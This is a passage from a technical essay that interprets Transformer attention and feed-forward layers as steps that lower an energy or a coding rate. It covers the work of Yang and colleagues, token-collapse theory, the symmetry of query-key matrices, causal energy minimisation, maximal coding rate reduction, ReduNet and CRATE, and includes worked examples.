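The energy falls at every step, and the tokens merge. In the Hopfield version, where the patterns stayed at $\pm1$, the state needed many steps to approach zero. Here both tokens move, so each step also brings the target closer. Once $a$ is small, $\tanh(a^2)$ is nearly $a^2$, and each update roughly cubes $a$. A fourth update would put the tokens at about $\pm0.0002$.

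### The quadratic term

Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns the full $E_1$, including the term $\tfrac12\sum_i\|z_i\|^2$. Neither of its two claims is quite right. According to the theorem, the update never raises $E_1$, and leaves it unchanged only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

Suppose all the tokens equal the same non-zero vector $c$. Every weighted average is then $c$, so the update leaves the tokens in place and $E_1$ does not change. But this configuration is not a stationary point of $E_1$, because the quadratic term has gradient $c$ at every token. $E_1$ would fall if all the tokens moved towards the origin together.

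The update can even raise the energy. For three one-dimensional tokens at 31, 31 and 30, it gives about 30.77, 30.77 and 30.55, and $E_1$ rises from 1403.57 to 1404.32. The update depends only on the differences between tokens, whereas the quadratic term depends strongly on their distance from the origin. Here the tokens get closer together, but their mean moves slightly outwards, and the quadratic term rises by more than the double sum falls.

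The error comes from the supplement's gradient step. With the quadratic term included, the full calculation gives a step that leaves token $i$ out of the weighted sum in the numerator but still counts it in the denominator, which pulls the tokens towards the origin. The published update includes the token in both places, so it is the step for the double sum alone, for which both parts of the theorem hold. The mistake barely affects the interpretation, since the quadratic term is constant when normalisation fixes the length of every token. It does change which states have the lowest energy, because without the quadratic term the energy is lowest whenever all the tokens coincide, at any point.

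### Adding weights and the feed-forward block

So far the layer has no weights. Yang and colleagues introduce them by measuring distances between transformed tokens $W^\top z_i$. The scores become $z_i^\top WW^\top z_j$, so in the notation for a standard head, $KQ^\top=WW^\top$. This matrix is symmetric, so token $i$ has the same score for token $j$ as $j$ has for $i$. It is also positive semidefinite, so no token can have a negative score with itself. The output is an average of the tokens themselves, with no separate value matrix.

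The feed-forward block has an energy of its own,

$$E_2(Z)=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(Z^\top W_fZ)+\tfrac12\|Z\|^2,$$

where $\|Z\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A gradient step of size $\alpha_2$ multiplies every token by the symmetric matrix $(1-\alpha_2)I-\tfrac{\alpha_2}{2}(W_f+W_f^\top)$. The ReLU then enters as a proximal step for the constraint that no entry may be negative.

The layer thus takes a step on one energy and then a step on the other, and doing so need not lower their sum. Consider again $f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and $g(z)=\tfrac12(z+1)^2$, now with steps shorter than the earlier size of 1. Their sum is lowest at 0. With steps of size 0.5, the state eventually alternates between $1/3$ and $-1/3$. With steps of size 0.1, it alternates between about 0.05 and $-0.05$. A pair of steps brings the state closer to the minimum when it is far from 0, but close to 0 each step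 undoes the other.

Yang and colleagues call this scheme alternating inexact minimisation and prove a general version of the result. They treat the two steps as a single gradient step on $h=f+g$ with an error. If both functions are smooth and strongly convex, $h$ cannot rise as long as

$$\|\nabla f(z)\|\le C\,\|\nabla h(z)\|,\qquad C=\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_2-\alpha_1+\alpha_1\alpha_2L_g},$$

where $\alpha_1\le\alpha_2$ are the step sizes and $L_g$ bounds how fast the gradient of $g$ changes. At the minimum of $h$, $\nabla h$ is zero but $\nabla f$ usually is not, so the condition has to fail nearby. For small enough steps it holds everywhere outside a ball that contains the minimum, and the ball shrinks as the steps get shorter. For long steps, the guarantee may cover only a region near the minimum of $f$.

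Applying this to a Transformer requires one more approximation. $E_1$ is not convex, so Yang and colleagues use a convex upper bound that depends on the current tokens and so changes at every layer. The ball surrounds the minimum of the current bound, which may not be a minimum of the energy. The ReLU adds another condition on the size of the gradient relative to the tokens. These conditions are hard to check in a real network, but the energy did fall on average from layer to layer in small sentiment classifiers with symmetric weights.

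### Clusters and collapse

If the lowest energy belongs to identical tokens, a network that fully minimised it would lose every difference between the words of a sentence. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, studied how tokens approach this state. Their tokens are unit vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that move in continuous time, as if each layer took an extremely small step:

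$$\dot x_i=P_i\Big(\frac1{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta x_i^\top x_j}x_j\Big),\qquad Z_i=\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta x_i^\top x_j}.$$

Here $\dot x_i$ is the velocity of token $i$, and $P_i$, which stands in for layer normalisation, removes the part of the motion that would change the token's length. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and there is no feed-forward block. Geshkovski and colleagues show that the sum of $e^{\beta x_i^\top x_j}$ over all pairs never decreases. For unit vectors $\tfrac12\|x_i-x_j\|^2=1-x_i^\top x_j$, so for $\beta=1$ this sum equals Yang and colleagues' double sum times a negative constant.

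In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point for every $\beta$ and almost every starting position. The exceptions include two tokens at opposite points of the sphere, which stay where they are because each pulls the other along a line through the centre. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, they converge exponentially fast.

In simulations the collapse has two stages. The tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest that real networks operate in the first stage, which would explain why trained models do not give every input token the same final vector, despite the theorem. They also passed a paragraph from Wikipedia through ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer. The inner products between tokens moved towards 1 over its 24 layers, and closer still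 when they applied the layer 48 times. The experiment used only one paragraph and a model chosen for its resemblance to the theory, but it shows clustering with learned weights and a feed-forward block.

Without residual connections, the collapse is much faster. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas that the output of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward blocks approaches a rank-one matrix doubly exponentially with depth. The two-token example behaves this way. If each layer cubes the distance, the number of zeros after the decimal point roughly triples.

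Several features of real networks could prevent total collapse. Residual connections slow it down but aren't enough alone, since Geshkovski and colleagues' equation already includes them. Depth is limited, so a network may stop while the clusters are still separate. The value matrix can also reverse the force. If it is minus the identity, the same energy decreases and the tokens repel each other, and a learned matrix can attract in some directions and repel in others. The feed-forward block can also move tokens apart, though the clustering theorems do not cover it. To counter collapse in their trained models, Yang and colleagues replaced the penalty on $\|Z\|^2$ with one on $\|Z-X\|^2$, where $X$ is the network's input, to keep each token near its starting vector.

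These mechanisms suggest different interpretations of the energy. If the network stops early, the energy describes the direction in which tokens move but not the goal. If value matrices or feed-forward blocks push tokens apart, the energy describes only part of what the layer does.

### Softmax and the symmetry of forces

The main objection to a joint energy is that it requires a symmetry that attention lacks. Part of the asymmetry comes from the softmax and would remain even if the weight matrices were symmetric. The softmax divides token $i$'s exponentiated scores by their sum $Z_i$ and token $j$'s by $Z_j$, so the influence of $i$ on $j$ usually differs from that of $j$ on $i$.

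A two-token example shows that self-attention fails the symmetric-Jacobian test. Suppose the tokens are one-dimensional, at 0 and 1, and all the matrices are the identity. Moving the token at 1 slightly changes the attention output of the token at 0 at a rate of 0.50, but moving the token at 0 changes the output of the token at 1 at a rate of only 0.07. If the Jacobian were symmetric, these rates would be equal.

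Sander and colleagues studied a continuous-time model in which all layers share weights and the value matrix is minus the symmetric query-key matrix. They proved that attention in this model follows the gradient of an energy if it is unnormalised or if the attention matrix is doubly stochastic, but not if it is normalised with softmax. In a doubly stochastic matrix, the weights each token gives sum to one, as do the weights it receives. Sinkhorn's algorithm produces such a matrix by alternately rescaling rows and columns, and softmax is its first step. In three Transformers that they trained for different tasks, the weights that most tokens received also came to sum to nearly one, although the training did not enforce this.

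Replacing the softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm raised the median accuracy of one 3D shape classifier from 86.3 to 88.4 per cent, but made almost no difference in translation. The method doesn't suit models that generate text from left to right. In these models the first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of one. Sinkhorn's algorithm also requires the weights each token receives to sum to one, so no later token can attend to the first. The same argument applies to each later token in turn, so the attention matrix is the identity and the tokens exchange no information.

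The softmax is nevertheless a weak objection to reading attention as descent, because dividing by $Z_i$ changes how far token $i$ moves but not its direction. Geshkovski and colleagues show that if the query-key matrix is symmetric and equals the value matrix, softmax attention in continuous time is a gradient flow under a metric that multiplies the squared speed of token $i$ by $Z_i$. This result is meaningful because the metric follows from an explicit formula and isn't chosen afterwards to make the dynamics fit. Yang and colleagues' proof likewise gives each token its own step size.

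### How symmetric are trained weights?

An energy function is harder to find when the score matrix is asymmetric, because one token may attract another that repels it, and the two can keep moving without any joint energy falling. Yang and colleagues cite work in which networks with symmetric weights imitate asymmetric ones by using longer token vectors. An energy would then exist for the longer vectors, but not necessarily for the original ones.

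Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the symmetry of query-key matrices in dozens of pretrained models. They split each matrix $M$ into a symmetric part $\tfrac12(M+M^\top)$ and a skew-symmetric part $\tfrac12(M-M^\top)$ and compared the sizes of the two. Their score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, $-1$ for a skew-symmetric one and about 0 for a large random matrix. These are medians over the layers of each model:

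| Model | Training task | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | fill in missing words | 0.72 |
| BERT-base | fill in missing words | 0.51 |
| ModernBERT-base | fill in missing words | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | predict the next word | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | predict the next word | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | predict the next word | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | predict the next word | 0.00 |

The printed formula for the score contains a factor of 2 that does not fit the score's stated range, so the intermediate values may be on a different scale. This factor does not affect which scores are zero or how the models rank.

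Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to the training task. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training adds a multiple of $z_iz_j^\top$ to the query-key matrix. A model that fills in missing words uses each token of a pair to predict the other, so training also adds a similar multiple of $z_jz_i^\top$, and the sum is roughly symmetric. A model that predicts the next word only uses the earlier token to predict the later one. The architecture may also contribute. Llama 3 and Mistral use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix, so their query matrices cannot all equal that key matrix unless the heads are identical.

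Symmetry can help when it suits the task. Saponati and colleagues trained small models to predict masked tokens, starting with equal query and key matrices so that their product was symmetric. On Wikipedia text, this reduced the final loss relative to random starting weights, from 0.984 to 0.812 with four layers and from 0.256 to 0.247 with twelve. On a smaller dataset of online comments, the twelve-layer model did slightly worse with the symmetric start. The product lost some symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than in the randomly initialised models.

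A joint energy with symmetric weights is therefore a fair approximation for models like BERT but a poor one for the language models now in general use. In the latter, tokens can't attend to later ones, so an early token influences later tokens but is never influenced by them. This makes the Jacobian asymmetric whatever the weights are.

### One energy for each token

One response is to give up the joint energy. Ren and colleagues assign an energy to a single token $z$ and treat the tokens $h_1,\dots,h_N$ that it attends to as fixed. Let $E_i=\tfrac12\|z-Wh_i\|^2$ be the cost of the distance between $z$ and a transformed version of $h_i$. The token divides a total weight of one among the others so as to minimise

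$$\sum_i p_iE_i+\tau\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

The first sum favours putting all the weight on the closest token, the second favours equal weights, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the balance. The best weights are proportional to $e^{-E_i/\tau}$, which is a softmax. With these weights, the expression equals the Helmholtz free energy, $F(z)=-\tau\log\sum_i e^{-E_i/\tau}$. Attention takes one gradient step on $F$ under the conditions on lengths and value matrices described earlier. If the lengths can vary up to a limit, the step lowers an upper bound on $F$. With several heads, the energy is the average of the heads' free energies.

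$W$ can be any matrix, since only $z$ moves and the force on $h_i$ need not match. This is in effect the Hopfield energy with a learned matrix in front of the patterns, and it has the same limitation. Suppose two tokens are both at $(1,0)$, each attends only to the other, and $W$ rotates vectors by 90 degrees. A full step of size 1 moves each token to $(0,1)$, the lowest point of its own energy. But its partner has moved too, so each energy is as high as before. The pair keeps circling, like the single rotating token described earlier, although every token minimises its own energy exactly at every layer. Ren and colleagues also replace the gradient step with a momentum step, which gives new designs but does not remove this problem.

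### Conditional energies for language models

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, apply the same idea to models that read from left to right. Token $j$ has a variable $x$, which starts at $z_j$, and an energy that depends on the fixed vectors $z_1,\dots,z_j$:

$$\epsilon(x\mid z_1,\dots,z_j)=-\sqrt p\,\sum_k\log\sum_{i\le j}\exp\!\Big(\frac{(K_k^\top z_i)^\top(Q_k^\top x)}{\sqrt p}\Big).$$

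The gradient at $x=z_j$ is $-\sum_kQ_k\sum_{i\le j}a_{ij}K_k^\top z_i$, where $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights of head $k$. A step of size 1 is therefore a multi-head attention block with its residual connection, provided $V_k=K_k$ and $O_k=Q_k$ in every head. The query and key matrices can differ, so the scores need not be symmetric. Because the energy is concave, it lies below its tangents, so a gradient step of any length lowers it. But the energy has no minimum. It generally falls without limit as $x$ grows in a suitable direction, and only normalisation keeps the vectors bounded.

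The feed-forward blocks of current language models are usually gated and compute $W_d\big((W_gz)\circ\sigma(W_uz)\big)$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Xu and colleagues use the energy $-(W_gz)^\top\phi(W_ux)$, where $\phi$ is an antiderivative of $\sigma$ and $z$ is again the fixed starting value. The gradient step gives the gated block with $W_d=W_u^\top$.

Holding this much fixed makes the requirement for an energy very weak. Any layer with update $u(z)$ takes a gradient descent step on the linear function $-u(z)^\top x$ if $z$ stays fixed while $x$ moves, so we learn little about a layer by showing that it has a conditional energy. The particular form of the energy is informative here because it forces some matrices to be equal, and ordinary Transformers do not satisfy those equalities. Experiments are needed to show whether a network can work under these constraints.

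Xu and colleagues trained such networks on the SlimPajama text dataset and compared them with Llama-style models at a scale of hundreds of millions of parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The equalities remove half of the attention parameters and a third of the feed-forward parameters. Replacing only the attention blocks had little effect on perplexity, while replacing only the feed-forward blocks made it worse. Widening the feed-forward blocks to restore the number of parameters improved perplexity modestly but required more computation.

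If a block minimises something useful, taking more steps should help. Xu and colleagues tested this by letting each block take two steps on its energy, with the same weights and the same fixed vectors. Perplexity improved consistently. With two steps, the attention blocks could outperform the Llama baseline with fewer parameters, while the feed-forward blocks came closer to the baseline but still did worse. Running the same residual block twice brought little or no gain, so the improvement does not come just from reusing the weights. This is better evidence for the energy than a matching formula, because the experiment changed the amount of optimisation and measured the effect.

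Taking three or more steps gave no consistent further gain in language models, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through repeated steps, although up to eight helped on a synthetic problem. Rescaling the gradient with learned matrices, in imitation of Newton's method, added little. Xu and colleagues also changed the energy by adding a diagonal matrix to each product of query and key matrices, which they found essential for good results. They avoided rotary position encodings, which are standard in Llama models, because these make the effective weights depend on the positions of both tokens and complicate the derivation.

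In a final test, they replaced both kinds of block throughout the network, with two steps in each. These models trained stably and reached perplexities comparable to those of the Llama baselines, with about half the attention parameters and two-thirds of the feed-forward parameters.

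## Coding rate as a measure of compression

The pairwise energy behind softmax attention is lowest when all the tokens are identical, so it can't describe the state a useful network should reach. Yi Ma and his collaborators instead chose a desirable final state and then looked for an objective that favours it. In that state, the tokens form compact groups that lie as far apart as possible. The researchers measure both compactness and separation by the number of bits needed to store the tokens.

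### Bits and volumes

Storing a vector of real numbers exactly would take infinitely many bits, so any practical code allows some error $\varepsilon$. The rate distortion of a distribution is the smallest average number of bits per vector that keeps the expected error below $\varepsilon$. It is intractable for most distributions, but Gaussians have a simple formula. Treating the $n$ tokens as samples from one Gaussian with mean zero gives the coding rate

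$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big).$$

To see why this measures a volume, let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which show how far the tokens extend in each of $d$ perpendicular directions. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so

$$R(Z)=\sum_{i=1}^d\log\sqrt{1+\frac{d\lambda_i}{n\varepsilon^2}}.$$

Each square root is roughly the number of positions the code can distinguish along one direction, and it equals 1 in a direction the tokens do not use. The product of the square roots is roughly the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that fit into the region the tokens occupy, and $R$ is the logarithm of this product. With natural logarithms, $R$ is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

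The identity matrix keeps $R$ finite even when the tokens lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, where their volume is zero and the usual entropy of a continuous distribution is not finite. Replacing $ZZ^\top$ with $Z^\top Z$ leaves the determinant unchanged. The entries of $Z^\top Z$ are inner products between tokens, which is how attention scores enter the derivation of CRATE.

$R$ only estimates the number of bits needed to store each token. The formula comes from a 2007 paper by Ma and three co-authors, which gives the full number of bits per token as $(1+d/n)R$. The two agree only when the number of tokens $n$ is much larger than the dimension $d$. Image Transformers often have fewer tokens than dimensions, so for them $R$ is better understood as a measure of spread than as a number of bits.

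### From labelled groups to learned subspaces

Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, first used the coding rate on labelled data. In their work the columns of $Z$ are the feature vectors of $n$ different images, where a Transformer would have the tokens of one image. Let $Z_k$ contain the $n_k$ vectors of class $k$. If each class has its own code, the average cost per vector is

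$$\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{n_k}{2n}\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{n_k\varepsilon^2}Z_kZ_k^\top\Big).$$

Maximal coding rate reduction means choosing features that maximise $R$ minus the rate needed to code each group of features separately. Stretching all the feature vectors would increase this difference, so their lengths have to be fixed.

For example, with $\varepsilon=1$, splitting two vectors at $(1,0)$ and two at $(0,1)$ into two classes gives a rate reduction of 0.144 nats if each class contains two identical vectors. The reduction is zero if each class contains one vector of each kind, because coding the classes separately then saves nothing.

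Yu, Chan and colleagues used this quantity as the training loss of an ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-18, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. When they corrupted half of the training labels, the network's accuracy was 84.3 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for the usual cross-entropy loss. They also trained without labels, treating 50 altered copies of each image as a class, but $R$ grew too quickly and training stalled. They then rescaled $R$ so that the features contracted before they expanded, which raised clustering accuracy from 57.0 to 68.4 per cent. These experiments show that rate reduction can be a useful training loss, but they don't test what individual layers do.

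Inside a Transformer, tokens have no class labels. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, therefore replaced the labelled groups with $K$ subspaces of dimension $p$. Each subspace has a $d\times p$ matrix $U_k$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Their model of a token is

$$z_i=U_{s_i}a_i+\sigma w_i,$$

where $s_i$ says which subspace the token belongs to, $a_i$ is a Gaussian vector of length $p$ and $\sigma w_i$ is a small amount of noise. The subspace coding rate projects all the tokens onto every subspace and adds up the rates:

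$$R^c(Z)=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^K\log\det\Big(I+\frac{p}{n\varepsilon^2}\,U_k^\top ZZ^\top U_k\Big).$$

The rate reduction is $R-R^c$. It doesn't require assigning tokens to groups, and a token can have components in several subspaces. The matrices $U_k$ are weights that training adjusts separately in each layer, so each layer has its own version of the objective, although the form is fixed in advance. As with other layer-dependent energies, an update that improves one layer's version may not improve the next layer's.

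### A worked example

Take two tokens in the plane, with $\varepsilon=1$ and the two coordinate axes as subspaces. Then $d=n=2$ and $p=1$, so the factor in front of $ZZ^\top$ is 1 in $R$ and ½ in $R^c$. For the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $ZZ^\top$ is the identity, which gives

$$R=\tfrac12\log(2\cdot2)=0.693,\qquad R^c=\tfrac12\log1.5+\tfrac12\log1.5=0.405.$$

The table compares these tokens with two other pairs. The last column is $\|Z\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries.

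| Tokens | $R$ | $R^c$ | $R-R^c$ | $\lVert Z\rVert_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 2 |
| $(1,0)$ twice | 0.549 | 0.347 | 0.203 | 2 |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 2.83 |

Merging the tokens lowers the rate reduction. $R^c$ alone would favour the merger, and the term $R$ prevents it.

The two diagonal tokens score as well as the tokens on the axes, although neither diagonal token lies in a subspace. With fixed subspaces, both rates depend on the tokens only through $ZZ^\top$. Multiplying $Z$ on the right by any $n\times n$ orthogonal matrix mixes the tokens but leaves $ZZ^\top$ unchanged. The two rates therefore contain no information about which token belongs to which subspace.

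Yu, Buchanan and colleagues add a sparsity penalty, for a related reason. Rotating the tokens and the subspaces together does not change the rate reduction, so it gives no preference to tokens with many zero entries. Their full objective, sparse rate reduction, is

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z)-\lambda\|Z\|_1,$$

where $\|Z\|_1$ replaces the number of non-zero entries because it is easier to optimise. With $\lambda=0.1$, the tokens on the axes score 0.088 and the diagonal tokens 0.005. The penalty picks out the right tokens here because the subspaces are the coordinate axes. If the subspaces were the two diagonals, the rates would be the same, and the penalty would still favour the tokens on the axes, which would now be the wrong ones.

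The positive values of $R-R^c$ in the table, and so the advantage of spread-out tokens, come entirely from a difference in precision. $R$ allows a total squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while $R^c$ allows that much in each subspace, or $2\varepsilon^2$ here. If both allowed the same error per coordinate, the reduction would be zero in all three rows. More generally, if the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the space, Fischer's inequality for determinants implies that $R-R^c$ is never positive at equal precision, and that it is zero when the projections onto different subspaces are uncorrelated. The formula still defines a usable objective, but its value is not a true saving in bits.

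### What is proved about the optimum

The main theorems concern the version with labels. Yu, Chan and colleagues assume that class $k$ spans at most $d_k$ dimensions and that the space has room for all the classes, so $d\ge\sum_kd_k$. At the maximum, the subspaces of different classes are then perpendicular. They also state that each class uses all its $d_k$ dimensions if

$$\varepsilon^4<\min_k\frac{n_k}{n}\frac{d^2}{d_k^2}.$$

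This second property distinguishes rate reduction from neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When a classifier trains for long enough with cross-entropy, the features of each class shrink to a single point, and these points move as far apart as possible. Collapse makes the coding rate of each class small, but it also makes the overall rate $R$ small. In *ReduNet*, Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021) therefore argue that maximising rate reduction prevents collapse and preserves the variety within each class.

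Whether it does depends on the precision. For example, suppose there are two classes, each containing two unit vectors in four dimensions. The two vectors in each class can coincide, or all four vectors can be perpendicular to one another.

| Precision $\varepsilon$ | Reduction, classes collapsed | Reduction, all perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 1.022 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.288 |

At $\varepsilon=1$ the collapsed arrangement has the better objective value, even though the stated condition holds ($1<2$). So $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than the condition requires.

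Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, removed the assumption about the dimension of each class and replaced the constraint on the lengths with a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|Z\|^2$, where $\lambda$ must lie below a stated bound. At every local maximum, the classes occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each class spreads equally in all the directions it uses. Every other point with zero gradient is a strict saddle, where the function curves upwards in some direction. Gradient ascent from a random start therefore almost always reaches a local maximum.

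The global maximum can be undesirable when the classes differ in size, because it gives the smallest classes as many dimensions as they can use and may leave the largest with none. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent in 100 dimensions on classes of 30, 70, 40 and 60 vectors. It reached a local maximum that gave the classes 24, 23, 27 and 26 dimensions. According to the theorem, the global maximum would give them 30, 0, 40 and 30. The local maximum is the better representation because it keeps all four classes.

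These results treat the feature vectors as free variables. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on balanced subsets of two image datasets and reached values extremely close to the theoretical maximum. They leave the sparse objective to future work, so the theorems don't cover CRATE's objective, which has learned subspaces and a sparsity penalty.

### ReduNet

Chan and colleagues turned the labelled objective into a network, which they first described in *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020). Each layer takes a gradient step that increases the rate reduction of the training set. For a vector $z$ in class $k$, the step is

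$$z\;\to\;z+h\Big(Ez-\frac{n_k}{n}C_kz\Big),$$

followed by rescaling to length 1, where

$$E=\alpha(I+\alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1},\quad C_k=\alpha_k(I+\alpha_kZ_kZ_k^\top)^{-1},\quad \alpha=\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2},\quad \alpha_k=\frac{d}{n_k\varepsilon^2}.$$

The matrix $E$ shrinks the components of $z$ along directions in which the data vary a lot, so adding $Ez$ moves $z$ towards directions in which the data vary little. The vector $C_kz$ is approximately the part of $z$ outside the subspace of its class, and subtracting it moves $z$ closer to that subspace.

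One computes $E$ and the $C_k$ directly from the current vectors, uses them to update the vectors, and repeats the calculation for the next layer, without backpropagation. A new image has no label, so the network estimates its class with a softmax that gives more weight to class $k$ when $C_kz$ is short. Chan and colleagues also use this estimate while building the network, so even on the training set the layers take only approximate gradient steps.

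On artificial data with three clusters, they built a stable network of 2,000 layers, although a couple of hundred were enough. They also built a 30-layer version from 500 images of handwritten digits. It classified 89.8 per cent of the test images correctly. Backpropagation on the full training set raised this to 97.8 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for the same architecture trained from random weights. The construction therefore provides good initial weights. But the later training used cross-entropy and did not force the matrices to keep the form that makes each layer a step on rate reduction.

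ReduNet did not scale to large problems. Each layer requires one matrix inverse per class and one for the whole dataset. With 1,000 classes and vectors of length 768, a single layer would store about 590 million numbers. Plain gradient ascent can also converge slowly, so the network may need hundreds of layers. Chan and colleagues expect the basic method to work when each class is already close to a subspace or a Gaussian, but real image classes are much more complicated. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that direct implementations have not been competitive on large real datasets. CRATE avoids the inverses by approximating the gradient, and its number of subspaces need not match the number of classes.

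### Measuring features without a task

The information bottleneck, when its target is the correct label, instead judges features by how well they serve a task. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues object that large models usually learn general features first and are applied to specific tasks later. Features that keep only what predicts one label may be useless for another. Yu, Chan and colleagues had earlier argued on practical grounds that mutual information is not well defined for continuous data confined to low-dimensional surfaces, whereas the coding rate has a formula that works at least for subspaces. In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues go further and present compression as the common principle behind denoising, lossy coding and much of representation learning.

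Yu, Buchanan and colleagues also criticise attempts to derive an objective from an existing network, including Yang, Huang and Wipf's, because the resulting objectives are usually too complex to interpret. This criticism is unconvincing for Yang, Huang and Wipf's objective, because a sum over distances between tokens is at least as easy to understand as rate reduction's difference of log-determinants. The better argument for rate reduction is that it specifies a final state in which the groups remain distinct.

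An objective that does not take the task into account can also reward the wrong features. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, trained a ResNet-18 with the labelled objective to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of each kind appeared against the matching background, land or water. On test images with mismatched backgrounds, accuracy was 46.8 per cent, and 10.9 per cent for waterbirds on land. Misleading backgrounds also reduce accuracy under many other training methods, so this experiment does not show that rate reduction is worse than the alternatives.

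Their theoretical example isolates the cause. Each input has one feature that always matches the label and another, such as the background, that disagrees with the label with probability $\delta$. Suppose the network ignores the reliable feature and maps the two backgrounds to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the rate reduction is 0.137, close to the maximum of 0.144, and a classifier trained on these vectors misclassifies 1 per cent of inputs. If the association reverses, so that $\delta=0.99$, the same classifier misclassifies 99 per cent. The rate reduction is still 0.137, because the reversal only swaps the matrices of the two classes, which leaves the formula's value unchanged.

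These features are nearly, but not exactly, optimal. In this example, if the features were exactly optimal, the best classifier on the training data could make errors after the reversal only if the test contained combinations that never occurred in training. Zhou and colleagues also tried requiring one linear transformation of the features to be optimal in several training environments at once. The background features meet this requirement too, because the best transformation keeps the two backgrounds perpendicular whichever label each one predicts.

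## Self-attention as a step that lowers the coding rate

Sparse rate reduction is useful for designing networks only if a layer can improve it with little computation. In CRATE, Yu and colleagues designed the attention block to lower the subspace coding rate $R^c$, and left the expansion term $R$ and the sparsity penalty to the feed-forward block. Because $R^c$ on its own is lowest when every token is zero, the attention block takes only one step towards the minimum.

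### From the gradient to attention

Let $X_k=U_k^\top Z$ be the $p\times n$ matrix of tokens projected onto subspace $k$, which has the learned basis $U_k$, and let $\beta=p/(n\varepsilon^2)$. The gradient of $R^c$ is then

$$\nabla R^c(Z)=\beta\sum_{k=1}^K U_kX_k\,(I+\beta X_k^\top X_k)^{-1}.$$

This gradient is exact and can be interpreted using ridge regression. Suppose we predict each projected token as a linear combination of all the projected tokens, penalising large coefficients. The prediction errors are the columns of $X_k(I+\beta X_k^\top X_k)^{-1}$. A gradient step therefore subtracts from each token some of its prediction error.

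The exact gradient requires $K$ matrix inverses in every layer. To avoid them, Yu and colleagues use the Neumann series $(I+A)^{-1}=I-A+A^2-\dots$ and keep its first two terms:

$$\nabla R^c(Z)\approx\beta\sum_kU_kX_k-\beta^2\sum_kU_kX_k\,(X_k^\top X_k).$$

This step is a poor approximation unless $A=\beta X_k^\top X_k$ is small. The series converges only if all the eigenvalues of $A$ are below 1. The non-zero eigenvalues of $A$ are among the $p$ eigenvalues of $\beta X_kX_k^\top$, whose average in each subspace is the mean squared length of the projected tokens divided by $\varepsilon^2$. So the series can converge only if that mean squared length is below $\varepsilon^2$. In that case, replacing every projected token with zero would already meet the permitted error, so the series diverges at any precision where there is something to encode.

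In the approximation, the inner products $X_k^\top X_k$ act as attention scores, but there is no softmax. Yu and colleagues add one because the tokens may come from different subspaces, and they want each token to draw only on tokens from its own. They treat the softmax weights as estimates of which tokens share a subspace.

The softmax is a design choice that changes both the size of the term and its symmetry. The coding rate stays the same if one token changes sign, because a vector and its negative lie on the same line. In the raw product, token $i$ contributes $x_i(x_i^\top x_j)$ to the update of token $j$, and this also stays the same if $x_i$ becomes $-x_i$. With a softmax, a token that points the opposite way gets a small weight and pulls token $j$ back towards the origin. For two tokens at $+1$ and $-1$ on a line, the raw sum for the first token is 2, and the softmax average is 0.762.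 The softmax therefore replaces the coding rate's grouping by shared subspace with grouping by similar direction.

Each head now outputs

$$H_k=X_k\operatorname{softmax}(X_k^\top X_k),$$

and $U_k$ carries the result back to length $d$. This is a standard head in which the query, key, value and output matrices all equal $U_k$, without the usual division by $\sqrt p$. The tied weights are not a separate assumption, since $U_k$ is the only matrix in the gradient. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 2021 that equal query, key and value matrices would be more sensible, and Yu and colleagues say that their derivation confirms this mathematically. It shows that equal matrices follow from this objective, but not that they are better for processing images or text.

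The first sum in the approximate gradient equals $\beta\big(\sum_kU_kU_k^\top\big)Z$. Yu and colleagues replace it with $\beta Z$. This is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the space, which requires $Kp=d$, and approximate otherwise. A gradient step of size $\kappa$ then becomes

$$Z-\kappa\nabla R^c(Z)\approx(1-\beta\kappa)\,Z+\kappa\beta^2\sum_kU_kH_k.$$

The network they built uses a different formula:

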